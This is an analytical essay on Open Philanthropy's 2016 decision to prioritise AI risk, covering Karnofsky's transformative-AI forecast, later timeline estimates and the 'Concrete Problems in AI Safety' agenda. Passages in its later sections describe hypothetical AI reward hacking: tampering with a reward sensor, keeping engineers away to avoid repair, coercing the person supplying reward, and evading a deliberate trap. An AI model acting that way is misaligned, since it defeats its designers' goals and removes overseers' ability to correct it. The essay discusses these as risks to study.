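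Javier Prieto first checked calibration. Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Staff did reasonably well, except that events they considered more than 90% likely happened only slightly more than half the time, though there were just eight such forecasts. Events to which staff gave an average chance of 6% happened 12% of the time. In a later discussion, Prieto reported that further tests found weak evidence of overconfidence overall.

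He also calculated the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between each forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Staff averaged 0.217, while someone who always says 50% would score 0.25. Staff did only modestly better than chance because they were not very good at separating events that would happen from those that wouldn't. Most forecasts took them seconds or minutes.

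Prieto pointed out that the people who made the forecasts usually scored them too, and might have resolved unclear cases in their own favour. The scored forecasts were also not a random sample. The bigger limitation for hits-based giving is that staff typically predicted whether a grantee would hire people, reach a milestone or deserve renewal. About half the forecasts looked ahead two years or less, and only 13% looked ahead four years or more. The forecasts give some evidence that staff understand their grantees, but almost none about how often a grant has a very large effect twenty years later.

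### The rule today

Coefficient Giving still follows the policy and still uses the example comparing a grant certain to prevent 500 deaths with one that has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Its *Hits-Based Giving*, dated November 2025, adds a warning that was not in the 2016 post. Staff suspect that their models and intuitions are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and that failed bets can have real costs. They therefore see uncertainty as a practical reason to prefer the safer grant, even when the riskier one looks better in theory. If the 10% chance were really 7%, the risky grant would prevent 350 deaths on average, fewer than the certain 500.

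Staff now also demand a clear strategy and goals. They still don't require strong evidence, but they don't fund a project if they aren't sure what success would look like. They look for people with strong track records, and their grantmakers forecast the odds of success and follow up on the results. Coefficient Giving still does this forecasting internally, although it closed its separate fund for forecasting in March 2026.

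The organisation has named some of its own hits and misses. The hits include its support from 2017 for the protein designer David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and for the campaign to let cities build more housing. Berger had found both areas disappointing in 2019, a verdict that may have come too early for some grants. The misses include gene drives, a technique for spreading genetic changes through wild mosquitoes, which has not yet saved lives from malaria, and advocacy for pandemic preparedness funding, most of which governments never approved. Staff chose these examples, so they can't be used to estimate its hit rate.

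Berger once expected the best grants to be either very safe, with quick feedback, or very risky, with an enormous payoff. He wrote in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that he now thinks high-impact grants can lie anywhere in between, including in policy advocacy and scientific research. He still counts work on global catastrophes among the long shots, where the possible benefit has to be large enough to make up for how little a funder learns along the way.

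## The estimate of a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years

The case for early grants on AI risk depended largely on whether very powerful systems might arrive soon enough for the grants to matter. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published on 6 May, Karnofsky (2016) put the chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years at 10% or more. He didn't expect to convince outsiders, because his view came from a large number of undocumented conversations. Instead, he described the kinds of evidence he had used and how much weight he gave each.

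### What counts as transformative AI

Karnofsky roughly defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or greater than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. He chose those two events because he thought they had permanently changed civilisation and had come largely from new technologies and ideas. If human ingenuity produced them, machines that greatly increase the supply of ingenuity might produce something similar.

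He also gave a more detailed definition, under which AI is transformative if it meets any one of three conditions. The first is that AI systems could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing another technology that people come to see as the main cause of such a transition. The second is that they could do, unaided and at about the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or accounted for more than half of the world's wages. The third is that technology built on AI itself, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes the main cause of such a transition.

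The science and work tests depend on what AI could do without people, so AI could pass them even if employers were slow to replace anyone and scientists kept working alongside the machines. The work test is the easiest to check. Nobody could be sure that a system had passed the science test until the technology it developed had changed the world, which might take decades. Karnofsky based the forecast on the detailed definition, which he admitted was far from precise. He also admitted that neither definition strictly implies the other.

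Similar terms usually refer to more capable systems. Bostrom's "superintelligence" greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest, and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) can do any intellectual task that a person can. A transformative system could have much narrower abilities. One of Karnofsky's examples is AI that reads the scientific literature, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments well enough to speed up science as much as the Scientific Revolution did. He also set aside whether such systems would be conscious or have emotions.

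This broad definition raises the probability, because AI could be transformative without matching people at everything. But it also covers outcomes such as mass surveillance, where the danger comes mainly from the people using the AI. The chance of a severe value alignment problem within 20 years must therefore be lower than the chance of transformative AI.

### How firmly Karnofsky held the estimate

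Karnofsky believed the probability was at least 10%, and considered this view "moderately robust and stable". He was also highly confident that it was at least 1%.

Karnofsky called an estimate robust if further study would probably not overturn it. You might give a 50% chance of heads both to a coin you have tossed a thousand times and to a bent coin you have never handled, but a few tosses could change your mind about the bent one. He was fairly but not highly confident that the most thorough possible investigation of transformative AI would put the chance at 10% or more, and highly confident that it would put the chance at 1% or more. He also thought it would take at least six to twelve months of further work or new information to bring his own estimate below 10%.

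Both figures are minimums, so his actual estimate may have been higher. As an invented example, suppose he thought there was a 70% chance that the ideal investigation would settle on 20% and a 30% chance that it would settle on 2%. His own probability should then be the weighted average, 14.6%. He never gave a single best guess in the post, only "at least 10%".

He wrote that AI risk would probably have been a focus area even without this view, but a lower priority. The 20-year window also affected individual grants, since the reviewers of MIRI's research later doubted that the research would help if transformative AI came within that time.

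### Surveys and hardware trends

Muehlhauser, by then on the staff, reviewed expert forecasts and measurable trends as evidence for Open Philanthropy. He thought only one survey of forecasts was worth much. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had surveyed the 100 most-cited living AI scientists and published the answers in 2014. They asked for the years by which the chance of "high-level machine intelligence" would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. They defined this as AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Other surveys had mostly questioned people outside AI, enthusiasts for human-level machines, or whoever happened to be at a particular conference.

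The survey's median date for a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2024, and the mean was 2034. For a 50% chance they were 2050 and 2072, and for 90% they were 2070 and 2168. The means are later because a few respondents gave very distant dates. Both 10% dates fall within 20 years of 2016, and high-level machine intelligence is mostly harder to achieve than transformative AI, so the survey seems at first to support an estimate above 10%.

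Karnofsky nevertheless gave the survey little weight. He suspected that nearly all the answers were off the cuff, and that few respondents had broken the question into parts they could investigate. Researchers who agree to answer such questions may also be unusually enthusiastic about AI, which would make their dates too early. Their dates might instead be too late if they projected past progress forward, because the field's funding and workforce were growing quickly. Stuart Russell had remarked that industry had probably invested more in five years than governments had since AI research began. Averaging the answers could also make the date too late, because it gives no extra weight to the few respondents working on an approach that may turn out to solve most of the problem.

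Muehlhauser also noted that people who have no idea when a technology will arrive may tend to place it 10 to 50 years away, because a sooner date seems to need a clear path and a later one sounds overconfident. In the forecasts he looked at, the typical date for human-level AI had moved about a year later with each passing year. If that was mostly habit, the survey's respondents would have given a date within Karnofsky's window whatever the state of the field.

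The hardware argument rests on an estimate of how much computation a human brain performs and a projection of when computers that powerful will be affordable. One method, associated with the roboticist Hans Moravec, implied that people could already rent that much power for about $3 an hour. Other assumptions gave dates from about 2019 to 2087. Estimates of the brain's computation differ by many orders of magnitude, and most AI scientists Muehlhauser had spoken to thought software would be the real obstacle. Computers have probably been powerful enough to match a honeybee's brain for a long time, but nobody can build a tiny robot that feeds itself and builds a home with others in the wild.

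The dates from hardware projections roughly agreed with the experts' dates, but Muehlhauser pointed out that many experts knew the famous hardware projections and may have relied on them. This makes the agreement weaker evidence than it seems. He gave a 70% interval of 10 to 120 years for high-level machine intelligence, and called even that unstable. He confidently predicted that it would not arrive within ten years, and that prediction has held.

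### Deep learning and the core open problems

Karnofsky put more weight on how AI was advancing. Many people he spoke to assumed that each human skill would need its own specialised methods, so that reading scientific papers, choosing a research question and designing an experiment would be separate problems. Others thought a few general methods might handle nearly all human skills. He believed AI's history mostly fitted the specialised view and neuroscience was compatible with either, but recent progress had strengthened the case for general methods.

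The main evidence was progress in deep learning. Daniel Dewey compiled a list of advances that had impressed or surprised AI researchers. In the ImageNet competition, programs get five guesses at the object in each photograph, and an error means that none was right. The best error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, compared with 5.1% for a trained person. On a standard set of recorded telephone calls, the error rate in transcribing speech fell from about 24% in 2011 to about 8% in 2015. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in four games out of five in March 2016. Dewey also listed a single system that reached human-like scores on many Atari games without separate tuning for each, which is closer to what the general view predicts.

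Karnofsky concluded that it was a live possibility that only one to three more breakthroughs as general as deep learning would let AI outperform people in enough fields to be transformative. The examples show that one method worked on several tasks that had each resisted progress, but not how many more such methods were needed. To judge that, he turned to three of his technical advisers, Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt.

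The three had spent months writing a list of "core open problems", kinds of reasoning that people can do but AI researchers had not yet reproduced. Open Philanthropy met at its offices with them and three other early-career researchers from universities and industry. All six continued to refine the list and discussed research that might solve each problem. When Karnofsky wrote, they had not decided whether to publish any of it, and he gave no details of their individual views.

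Karnofsky described the six researchers' general conclusions. Their list of problems was not clearly very long, though they might have missed many. Several problems might share a solution, and many might yield to further work on deep learning. None clearly required many major breakthroughs, decades of trial and error or further study of the brain. Unsupervised learning, in which a system learns from unlabelled data, might turn out to be very hard and slow everything down, but the researchers saw no reason to be confident of that. Karnofsky contrasted AI with growing meat from stem cells, where he could name several difficult steps and knew that experiments and regulators would delay some of them. Together, the researchers' views suggested a probability of 10% or more that transformative AI would arrive within 20 years.

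Karnofsky's own estimate is the same. He had said that surveys and trends were not his main inputs, and that a longer or more varied list of problems, or lower figures from the advisers, could have led him to assign a much lower probability. So the forecast rests mostly on six people seeing no clear obstacle. This is some evidence, because people who know a field well can usually name its obstacles. But Muehlhauser had found that when he changed someone's mind about one part of their reasoning on timelines, their overall date rarely moved, and he wondered whether the same was true of his own. The advisers may have derived a probability from the problems, or they may have started with a feeling about the probability and found the problems consistent with it.

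### Advisers who were also friends

Karnofsky admitted that his three advisers were relatively junior, were close friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism, and did not represent researchers in general. He relied on them because they were at the forefront of the field and willing to spend many hours on speculative work that would do little for their careers. He knew of no comparable discussions among other researchers that he could listen in on.

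As a check, Karnofsky and his colleagues described their main conclusions to a significant number of other AI researchers and "saw few signs that our take is clearly unreasonable". That is a low standard, since a busy researcher may consider a forecast too high without calling it clearly unreasonable. The conversations were also confidential and often short. Karnofsky would have preferred a long exercise in which leading researchers from many branches of AI debated the question and revised their estimates, but he doubted that enough of them would take part.

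He told readers which parts of his argument they could check. Anyone could look up the surveys and the hardware projections, and most experts would probably agree that nobody knew how general future methods would be. Even with the list of open problems, an outsider could check the judgement about them only by becoming an expert or forming a similarly trusting relationship with one. Other readers had to accept that judgement on trust, although it contributed most to the 10% estimate.

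Some leading researchers seemed to disagree. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of Baidu, had compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He said such AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away, so he did not know how to work on it productively. Karnofsky thought Ng could be right about certain forms of AI, but he had found no systematic argument for timelines that long, and he preferred to rely on surveys rather than brief public remarks.

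Ng and Karnofsky were answering slightly different questions. Ng was discussing AI that "turns evil", and he added that he didn't know when it would come. AI could replace half the world's paid work without turning evil. Ng was mainly claiming that nobody can usefully work on so remote a problem, which could be true even if Karnofsky's 10% was also right. Ng had much more experience than the three advisers, and Karnofsky did not say whether any of the more senior researchers he consulted had gone through the list of open problems as carefully as the advisers had.

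### False alarms and Pascal's Mugging

People often told Karnofsky that AI researchers had predicted success before and been wrong. Muehlhauser read several histories of the field and tracked down the original predictions. He found that there had been real hype about human-level machines, which peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that later accounts often exaggerated it. In a 1973 survey, almost all the computer scientists who answered expected human-level machines to take more than 20 years. After 1973, few experts treated human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about "expert systems", commercial programs for narrow tasks.

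Karnofsky accepted that Open Philanthropy might well have believed the early optimists, but he counted only one such episode and thought that too few to discredit researchers' forecasts in general. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule of thumb in statistics, supports him on this narrow point. If all you know is that something failed in its only attempt, the rule gives the next attempt a one in three chance of success. One false alarm is a reason for caution, but it can't bring the probability below 10%. However, that episode was also the only available test of how well AI researchers judge that they are close, and they failed it.

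The other complaint was that such an extreme claim needs unusually strong evidence. Karnofsky replied that comparable transitions had happened twice in about 10,000 years, the second within the last 300. The starting probability depends heavily on which of these periods you use. Two events in 10,000 years is a rate of 0.4% per 20 years, while one in 300 years is nearly 7%. He favoured something closer to the higher rate, because each transition had sped up innovation and so arguably made another more likely. Even so, history alone gives less than 10%, so the estimate also depends on evidence about AI.

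A third problem was that Karnofsky had rejected Pascal's Mugging in his 2012 critique of MIRI. He still held that being unable to prove a probability very low is no reason to call it reasonably high. But he thought this case was different because his team had investigated thoroughly and could have reached a lower figure. He also believed he could tell a 10% chance from a 5% one. He gave no more than a 5% chance to each of two other developments within 20 years, stem-cell meat competing with ordinary meat and a single, extremely effective drug against many cancers reaching the market. He said that without investigation, these might have looked about as likely as transformative AI.

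The reply gives good reason to think that Karnofsky had not just rounded up a tiny number. But it addresses only one of the numbers needed to estimate a grant's value. To use invented figures, if transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving, a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe without outside help, and a grant has a one in 10,000 chance of preventing that catastrophe, then the grant has a one in a million chance of making the difference. A funder who accepted Karnofsky's forecast could therefore still face the problem of Pascal's Mugging when deciding whether to make the grant.

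### Halfway to 2036

The 20-year period ends in May 2036. No AI system has yet met any of Karnofsky's three tests, but this is weak evidence about whether his estimate was right. If transformative AI has not arrived by then, that will barely distinguish a 10% forecast from a 1% forecast, since the two imply a 90% and a 99% chance of that outcome. If it has arrived, the evidence will favour the 10% forecast by ten to one.

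Ten years without transformative AI count slightly against Karnofsky's estimate. If he had spread exactly 10% evenly over the 20 years, only about 5% would be left for the second half. But most of the evidence from those years has favoured the view that AI advances through general methods rather than specialised ones. The same broad methods now write software, draft prose and solve mathematical problems, and forecasters have moved their predicted dates earlier.

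In 2020, Open Philanthropy returned to the question and asked its senior researcher Ajeya Cotra when human-level AI would arrive, according to *Biological Anchors*, a review by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, using guesses based on biology, such as the computation a human brain performs. She then projected when developers could afford that much. Her median was about 2050, and she put the chance by 2036 at roughly 15%. Her method was far more elaborate than Karnofsky's, but her 2036 figure was only slightly above his minimum.

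In 2022 Cotra raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 to about 35% and moved her median to about 2040. One reason was that she had previously pictured AI that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, but now thought automating most AI research might be enough. If the field needed ten more years to build an AI scientist, and automated researchers made it ten times faster, the work would take one year.

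Her 2020 forecast had also underestimated progress. In his 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander found that Cotra had come close on how much companies would spend and how quickly computing would get cheaper. But she assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, and later data suggest about 200%. She had acknowledged spending the least time on this input. Overall, she expected the effective computation behind the largest models to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. A trillion-fold increase, roughly what Alexander has in mind, takes about 22 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster.

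Karnofsky's view changed less. In *Where AI forecasting stands today*, a 2021 post on his blog Cold Takes, he put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. An outside review, *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, pointed out that six of the nine pieces of work he summarised came from Open Philanthropy. The reviewers broadly agreed with his reading of the nine, but relying so heavily on one organisation's work repeats a weakness of 2016, when he also relied mainly on people he already trusted.

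Critics have since attacked the estimate from the opposite side to Ng. Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, argued that the funder's dates had been much too late and had controlled its grants. He did not accept the concession of 10% by 2036 as a defence, and compared it to telling passengers on a sinking ship that there was a 10% chance of going down as early as next week. In reply, a researcher who had worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI agreed that Open Philanthropy's median around 2020 was roughly 30 years away. But he thought this made little difference to its technical grants, because people prefer to plan for short timelines, where their work can have more influence. He thought that acting on a real chance of AGI within two decades, when most people considered it remote, was "a great call in hindsight".

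The reply is convincing about the decision to enter the field, which required only a non-negligible probability. Yudkowsky has a better case about the number. "At least 10%" would be true even if the right figure were 40%, but Cotra's 15% estimate suggests that by 2020 the minimum had become close to what Open Philanthropy believed.

Forecasts made in 2026 are hard to compare with Karnofsky's because nearly all of them concern different milestones. Cotra wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that changing the definition can double or triple the median for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years. Several recent forecasts concern the automation of AI research, which might lead to transformative AI without itself meeting any of the 2016 tests. In January 2026, Cotra gave a 10% chance that this automation would be nearly complete by the end of the year, meaning that the leading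 company could dismiss all its technical staff and slow down by less than a quarter. She gave a 5% chance that an AI would beat the best human expert in every field by then.

A month later, she published *I underestimated AI capabilities again* on Planned Obsolescence. She was by then working at METR, which measures what AI systems can do. In January she had expected that by December the best AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. By February METR had already measured a task length of about 12 hours, with very wide error bars, and she now expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year. She still thought AI research was much more likely to be fully automated within three to five years than in 2026.

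METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives a median of late 2032 for near-total automation of AI research and development. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a researcher at the AI safety group raised the probability of full automation by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a bit below 30%. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts a narrower milestone, when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's best-known forecaster, moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. The group had earlier moved its forecast for autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s, as Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported. Forecasts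 that shift by years within months, in either direction, are not robust in Karnofsky's sense.

Others expect a longer wait. According to Astral Codex Ten, the dates for AGI discussed in 2026 ran from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and later ones came mainly from people who expect the current approach to AI to fail. Even a median in the 2040s is consistent with Karnofsky's 10% estimate, because a forecaster can expect a long wait and still see a fair chance of a short one, as Cotra did in 2020.

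## Why AI risk became the priority for 2016

Karnofsky drew on the forecast in a second post on the funder's blog that May, subtitled *The Philanthropic Opportunity*. He announced that AI risk would get higher priority that year than any other focus area, and justified the choice by Open Philanthropy's three usual criteria, rating the cause's importance extremely high, its neglectedness high and its tractability reasonable. He expected AI to be good for the world on balance, through better medical diagnosis, fewer traffic accidents and faster science, and he did not think the risks he described applied to the systems of 2016.

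### Importance

Transformative AI could speed up the invention of another enormously powerful technology, which authoritarian rulers or terrorists might obtain. Karnofsky called this misuse risk. He thought the possible damage was nearly limitless and might be permanent, though he didn't want misuse to dominate people's thinking about AI any more than about other powerful technologies.

Accident risk is the risk of great harm that nobody intends. As a system gets better at pursuing a goal, its methods become harder to predict and understand. The system may do harm because of the value alignment problem, or because its surroundings change and it fails to adjust. People might not catch the problem in time, because a harmful action can look like a clever one and may appear only in complicated real situations that tests didn't reproduce. Institutions racing to deploy such systems would take fewer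 precautions.

Karnofsky's worked example was a system trained by reinforcement learning. DeepMind's Atari player receives the game score as its reward and learns which controller inputs raise it. The player can't affect anything outside the game. A much more capable system acting in the real world could instead alter the sensor that reports its reward so that it always shows the maximum, which would solve the problem the programmers set without doing what they wanted.

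The same logic applies to resisting being switched off. Suppose a system scores 60 points a day for doing its job properly and 100 a day if it tampers with its sensor. If engineers repair the sensor after one day, the tampering gains 40 points. If the system can keep the engineers away for 1,000 days, it gains 40,000, so the highest-scoring plan includes keeping them away. A weaker system would not find this plan and would look safe in testing.

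Karnofsky did not think a catastrophic accident was very likely. He expected people to take precautions, and he thought only certain kinds of transformative AI could cause such an accident. But the people he consulted disagreed widely about the size of the risk, and he said his own view might change significantly within a year.

Karnofsky ranked a third group of risks lower. AI might automate driving, manufacturing and many other jobs, which could worsen inequality and leave many people with poorer work. He expected these changes to come gradually enough for society to respond, to stop short of a global catastrophe, and to attract more attention from others. The first reason is the weakest, since he also warned that AI might improve quickly and unexpectedly if a few breakthroughs had very general uses. Dewey (2017), in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, a talk on the programme's first year,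 noted that self-driving cars had reached the roads more slowly than people expected, and thought a long delay between laboratory and market might end in a big jump.

Karnofsky judged the stakes of AI risk to be so much higher than those of Open Philanthropy's existing work on American policy that they more than made up for the issue having only a 10% chance of mattering within 20 years. In expected value terms, this requires stakes more than ten times as high.

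The argument needs a second discount for the chance that transformative AI leads to a catastrophe. If that chance were 5%, an invented figure, and the catastrophe killed a tenth of the 7.4 billion people then alive, the expected loss after both discounts would be 3.7 million lives. Few national reforms affect that many people, and the figure excludes anyone not yet born. But if the chance were one in 10,000, the expected loss would be 7,400 lives, which is serious but no reason to put the cause above all others. The argument depends on a probability that Karnofsky never published and on which he found much disagreement.

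He could think of no other development that was as likely to transform the world in the same period and had as wide a gap between its best and worst outcomes. In a footnote, he acknowledged that a few other causes might be comparably important, though none more so. He also considered 20 years a short time for a philanthropist, because the gifts he admired had often taken decades to produce results.

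### Neglectedness

Karnofsky considered work on reducing the risks of AI neglected, although AI research as a whole had a large academic presence and plenty of corporate money. Open Philanthropy had already described the institutes doing this work as few and relatively small. Most were connected to effective altruism, and hardly anyone in them had much experience of mainstream AI research. Mainstream researchers had little career incentive to take up the subject. Karnofsky also saw a shortage of institutions with substantial policy expertise that could work out how governments, companies and scientists should respond as transformative AI approached.

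Karnofsky knew of only one other private funder on a similar scale, Musk, who had supplied most of the money for the Future of Life Institute's three-year grants programme. By May 2016 Musk was putting his time and a good deal of funding into OpenAI, then a nonprofit AI company, and Karnofsky thought this left a gap for Open Philanthropy to fill. The evidence for a gap was ambiguous, because OpenAI also aimed to reduce the risks, so Musk had moved his money within the field more than out of it. Karnofsky's own reservations included the possibility that well-funded laboratories would cover everything useful. His case was stronger for university research and policy analysis, which OpenAI was less likely to fund.

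Despite fears of crowding, Dewey reported in 2017 that few other funders had entered the field, although he had thought it quite possible that they would. In 2016 alone Open Philanthropy recommended about $11 million in AI grants, more than Musk had given for the three-year programme. Interest has since grown enormously. *AI in 2025*, the opening remarks from a San Diego workshop on AI alignment, mentions over 300 attendees and an explosion of interest after ChatGPT's release. But the industry has grown too. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), revenues from the most advanced models rose by over 400% in a year, and Singapore convened researchers that May partly to attract enough investment for safety research to keep up.

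### Tractability

Karnofsky's biggest doubt had long been whether anyone could do useful work so early. Transformative AI might be more than 100 years away, and by then the methods might have changed so much that research done in 2016 would be irrelevant.

Two things weakened this doubt. He now saw a real chance that transformative AI would arrive within 20 years, in which case the methods would probably be less unfamiliar. He had also talked to more people about open technical problems, and concluded that many were worth working on however long the wait. The first reason doesn't make early work useful if transformative AI arrives later, but the 10% discount already allows for that. However, it makes the cause's importance and tractability depend on the same forecast, so an error there would weaken the case for both. The second reason doesn't depend on that forecast, but it relied heavily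 on the judgement of the technical advisers.

The problems Karnofsky had in mind included getting a system to learn what people value by observing their behaviour, making its reasoning understandable, and proving mathematically that it meets a specification. He thought solutions might reduce accident risks directly or lead to methods that would. Even if they did neither, the work might attract people who would be ready when the danger was closer. This argument is reasonable, but it makes failure hard to recognise, since almost any grant that brings in researchers can count as a success. Karnofsky partly guarded against this by saying the people should be doing good and plausibly useful work. Dewey later proposed tracking the quality and size of the field, because nobody can run repeated experiments on the long-term future. That would show whether the grants were building a field, but not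 whether the field was making AI safer.

Karnofsky was less sure about work on misuse and policy. He thought government regulation of AI in 2016 would probably be unhelpful or even harmful, by slowing useful systems or driving research underground or abroad. He also thought that paying people to discuss misuse would give them an incentive to attract attention, which might hasten such regulation, but that the subject was already attracting enough exaggerated attention to make premature regulation a real risk. He was therefore interested in funding institutions that could say credibly whether and when governments should intervene, even if for the foreseeable future they only argued against it.

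His objection was about timing, since it assumed that the AI of the day posed few risks, and the funder later changed its position. Institutions able to judge the timing were hard to create. Dewey said in 2017 that Open Philanthropy was "not really sure how to build this field". It had found no academic discipline whose members already understood geopolitics, technology policy and machine learning, so its strategy grants were scattered and experimental.

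### What "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" added

In his May post, Karnofsky named the technical problems in one long sentence and explained only the one involving a reward sensor. On 24 June he added a link to a much fuller treatment, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). *Concrete Problems* defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may come from poor design, and described five research problems, illustrating each with an imaginary robot that cleans an office.

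| Problem | What goes wrong | The cleaning robot |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The objective covers the task and ignores everything else | Knocks over a vase because that is quicker |
| Reward hacking | The system scores well in a way that defeats the purpose | Disables its own vision so that it finds no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Checking what people really want costs too much to do often | Must tell stray sweet wrappers from stray phones with few chances to ask |
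| Safe exploration | Trying things out in order to learn does damage | Puts a wet mop in an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | Conditions differ from those in training | Uses office habits on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

They also explained why the obvious fixes fail. One way to prevent side effects is to penalise the robot for any difference between the room now and the room at the start, but then the robot would also resist changes that other people make. A better penalty compares the room with how it would have looked had the robot done nothing. But doing nothing can be dangerous when the robot is carrying a heavy box.

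Karnofsky's reward sensor is an example of reward hacking. Amodei and colleagues considered it a particularly difficult case, because any reward, even a score in a board game, has to exist physically somewhere, and a system that can act widely enough could tamper with it. If a person supplies the reward, the system could gain by coercing that person. One proposal was to score the system's plans by the future they would lead to, so that designers could penalise a plan to take control of the reward before the system carried it out. Another was to leave a deliberate weakness in the system and watch for any attempt to exploit it, though Amodei and colleagues acknowledged that a sufficiently capable system might see through the trap and do something less obvious.

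"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was useful to Karnofsky mainly because it described problems researchers could start on immediately. Amodei and colleagues suggested, for example, training a program to move a block through a room full of vases without telling it to avoid them, and training another to play Atari games while seeing its true reward only a few times. They noted that programs already won video games by exploiting bugs, so reward hacking was no longer hypothetical.

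In "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", Amodei and colleagues deliberately avoided superintelligence, arguing that extreme scenarios were unnecessary and could make the discussion too speculative. A machine-learning researcher could therefore work on the problems it described without believing Karnofsky's forecast. For the same reason, the paper supports only his claim about tractability. Amodei and colleagues found the risk of larger accidents hard to gauge, and nobody could yet know whether a method that stops a robot from breaking a vase would restrain a system capable of transforming the world.

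"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was not independent support for prioritising AI risk. Its six authors, who included all four of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, thanked Karnofsky, Beckstead and Dewey for helpful discussions. The 2015 grants programme that Open Philanthropy had co-funded supported Christiano's part. But the paper also received detailed feedback from prominent researchers such as Peter Norvig and Ilya Sutskever, and its reasoning, unlike the advisers' list of core open problems, was public.

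### A bet of staff time

Karnofsky was mainly committing senior staff time, which was scarcer than money. He normally preferred causes with plenty of grants ready to make, and AI risk had few. In line with hits-based giving, he thought the case for AI risk was strong enough to override this preference. He also expected a year of groundwork to lead to better opportunities.

He planned to fund organisations already working on the risks, where staff could investigate a grant quickly. He also wanted to fund research on the most important technical problems, through academic centres, calls for proposals, workshops or individual scientists. Other grants would support independent analysis of strategy and policy, and fellowships for people who would learn about both machine learning and its risks. Technical experts would have a large part in the decisions. He wrote that Open Philanthropy would not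 have joined the 2015 programme if its nontechnical staff had been choosing the grant recipients.

To test the plan, staff approached AI researchers they didn't already know well, looking especially for sceptics. By the time of the post they had requested 35 conversations and held 25, about three-quarters of them with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private laboratories. They met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected, and most people seemed generally supportive. This made Karnofsky slightly more optimistic.

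"Slightly" was the right word, because a few well-known researchers whom staff suspected of being highly sceptical had declined to talk. If two of the 25 people interviewed were strong sceptics, the share was 8%. It would rise to 34% if all ten missing researchers were sceptics too, though some of them may not have found time yet. Most of the people interviewed had also spent little time on the subject. Karnofsky had stopped treating the silence of such people as evidence against AI risk, so their polite approval should not count for much as evidence for it.

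### The review after a year

Karnofsky had promised to review the cause formally after about a year and reconsider how much senior staff time it deserved. His *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017* covers it in four short paragraphs. The 2016 grants included $2.4 million for the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms, about $2 million for the Future of Humanity Institute, and grants to Berkeley and MIRI. AI risk received about $11 million, less than biosecurity ($21 million), criminal justice reform ($20 million) or farm animal welfare ($15 million), which is consistent with a commitment mostly of staff time rather than money.

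He reported that staff felt much better informed and still found the cause highly promising. Dewey would continue to work on it full time, and Karnofsky, Beckstead and Helen Toner part time. They could not yet point to any tangible impact.

Karnofsky also wrote that the work had not required cutting any other top-priority work. This is true only in a narrow sense, because the plan for 2016 had set no goal for scientific research, partly because AI would occupy senior staff. The review was also a weak test of the decision. Nobody expected results within a year, so staff could check little beyond whether they had learned a lot and made some grants. Karnofsky did not say whether he had changed his mind about how likely a catastrophic accident was.

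Dewey came closer to a real review in his 2017 talk by going back through the tests. He thought the 10% forecast was still plausible, and said that staff now asked of each project whether it would be useful if human-level AI came within about 20 years. Tractability looked better than before because it had been easier than expected to interest researchers in the problems. Staff completed an internal review of the AI grants that year, but in *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018* Karnofsky said only that they might publish a summary. By then, spending on AI risk had caught up with the staff time devoted to it. AI risk received about $40 million of the $95 million recommended across the four main causes in 2017, although a single grant to OpenAI accounted for $30 million of that.

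### Objections to starting so early

Some critics accepted that AI might one day be dangerous but saw no point in spending money on the risk yet. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, the economist said that now was probably not the right time, whatever the effort. A good argument for waiting is that money saved today can pay for research once people know what the dangerous systems look like.

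Karnofsky answered that philanthropy is at its best when it supports the slow growth of a field, which money can't produce at short notice. Dewey added that training doctoral students was among the best preparations even if transformative AI came soon, because the students already had most of the skills. These arguments are stronger for training people than for funding particular research results, which may well go out of date. Open Philanthropy was also not spending everything early, since its 2016 AI grants were roughly a tenth of what it recommended that year.

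Other researchers told Dewey that engineers would solve the safety problems anyway, because a system that doesn't do what its operators want is no use to them. He replied that if the problems turned out to be easy, having built the field would still be "pretty good". But the money could otherwise have gone to biosecurity, and the students could have worked on something else. His better point was that researchers disagreed too widely for anyone to safely assume the problems would be easy.

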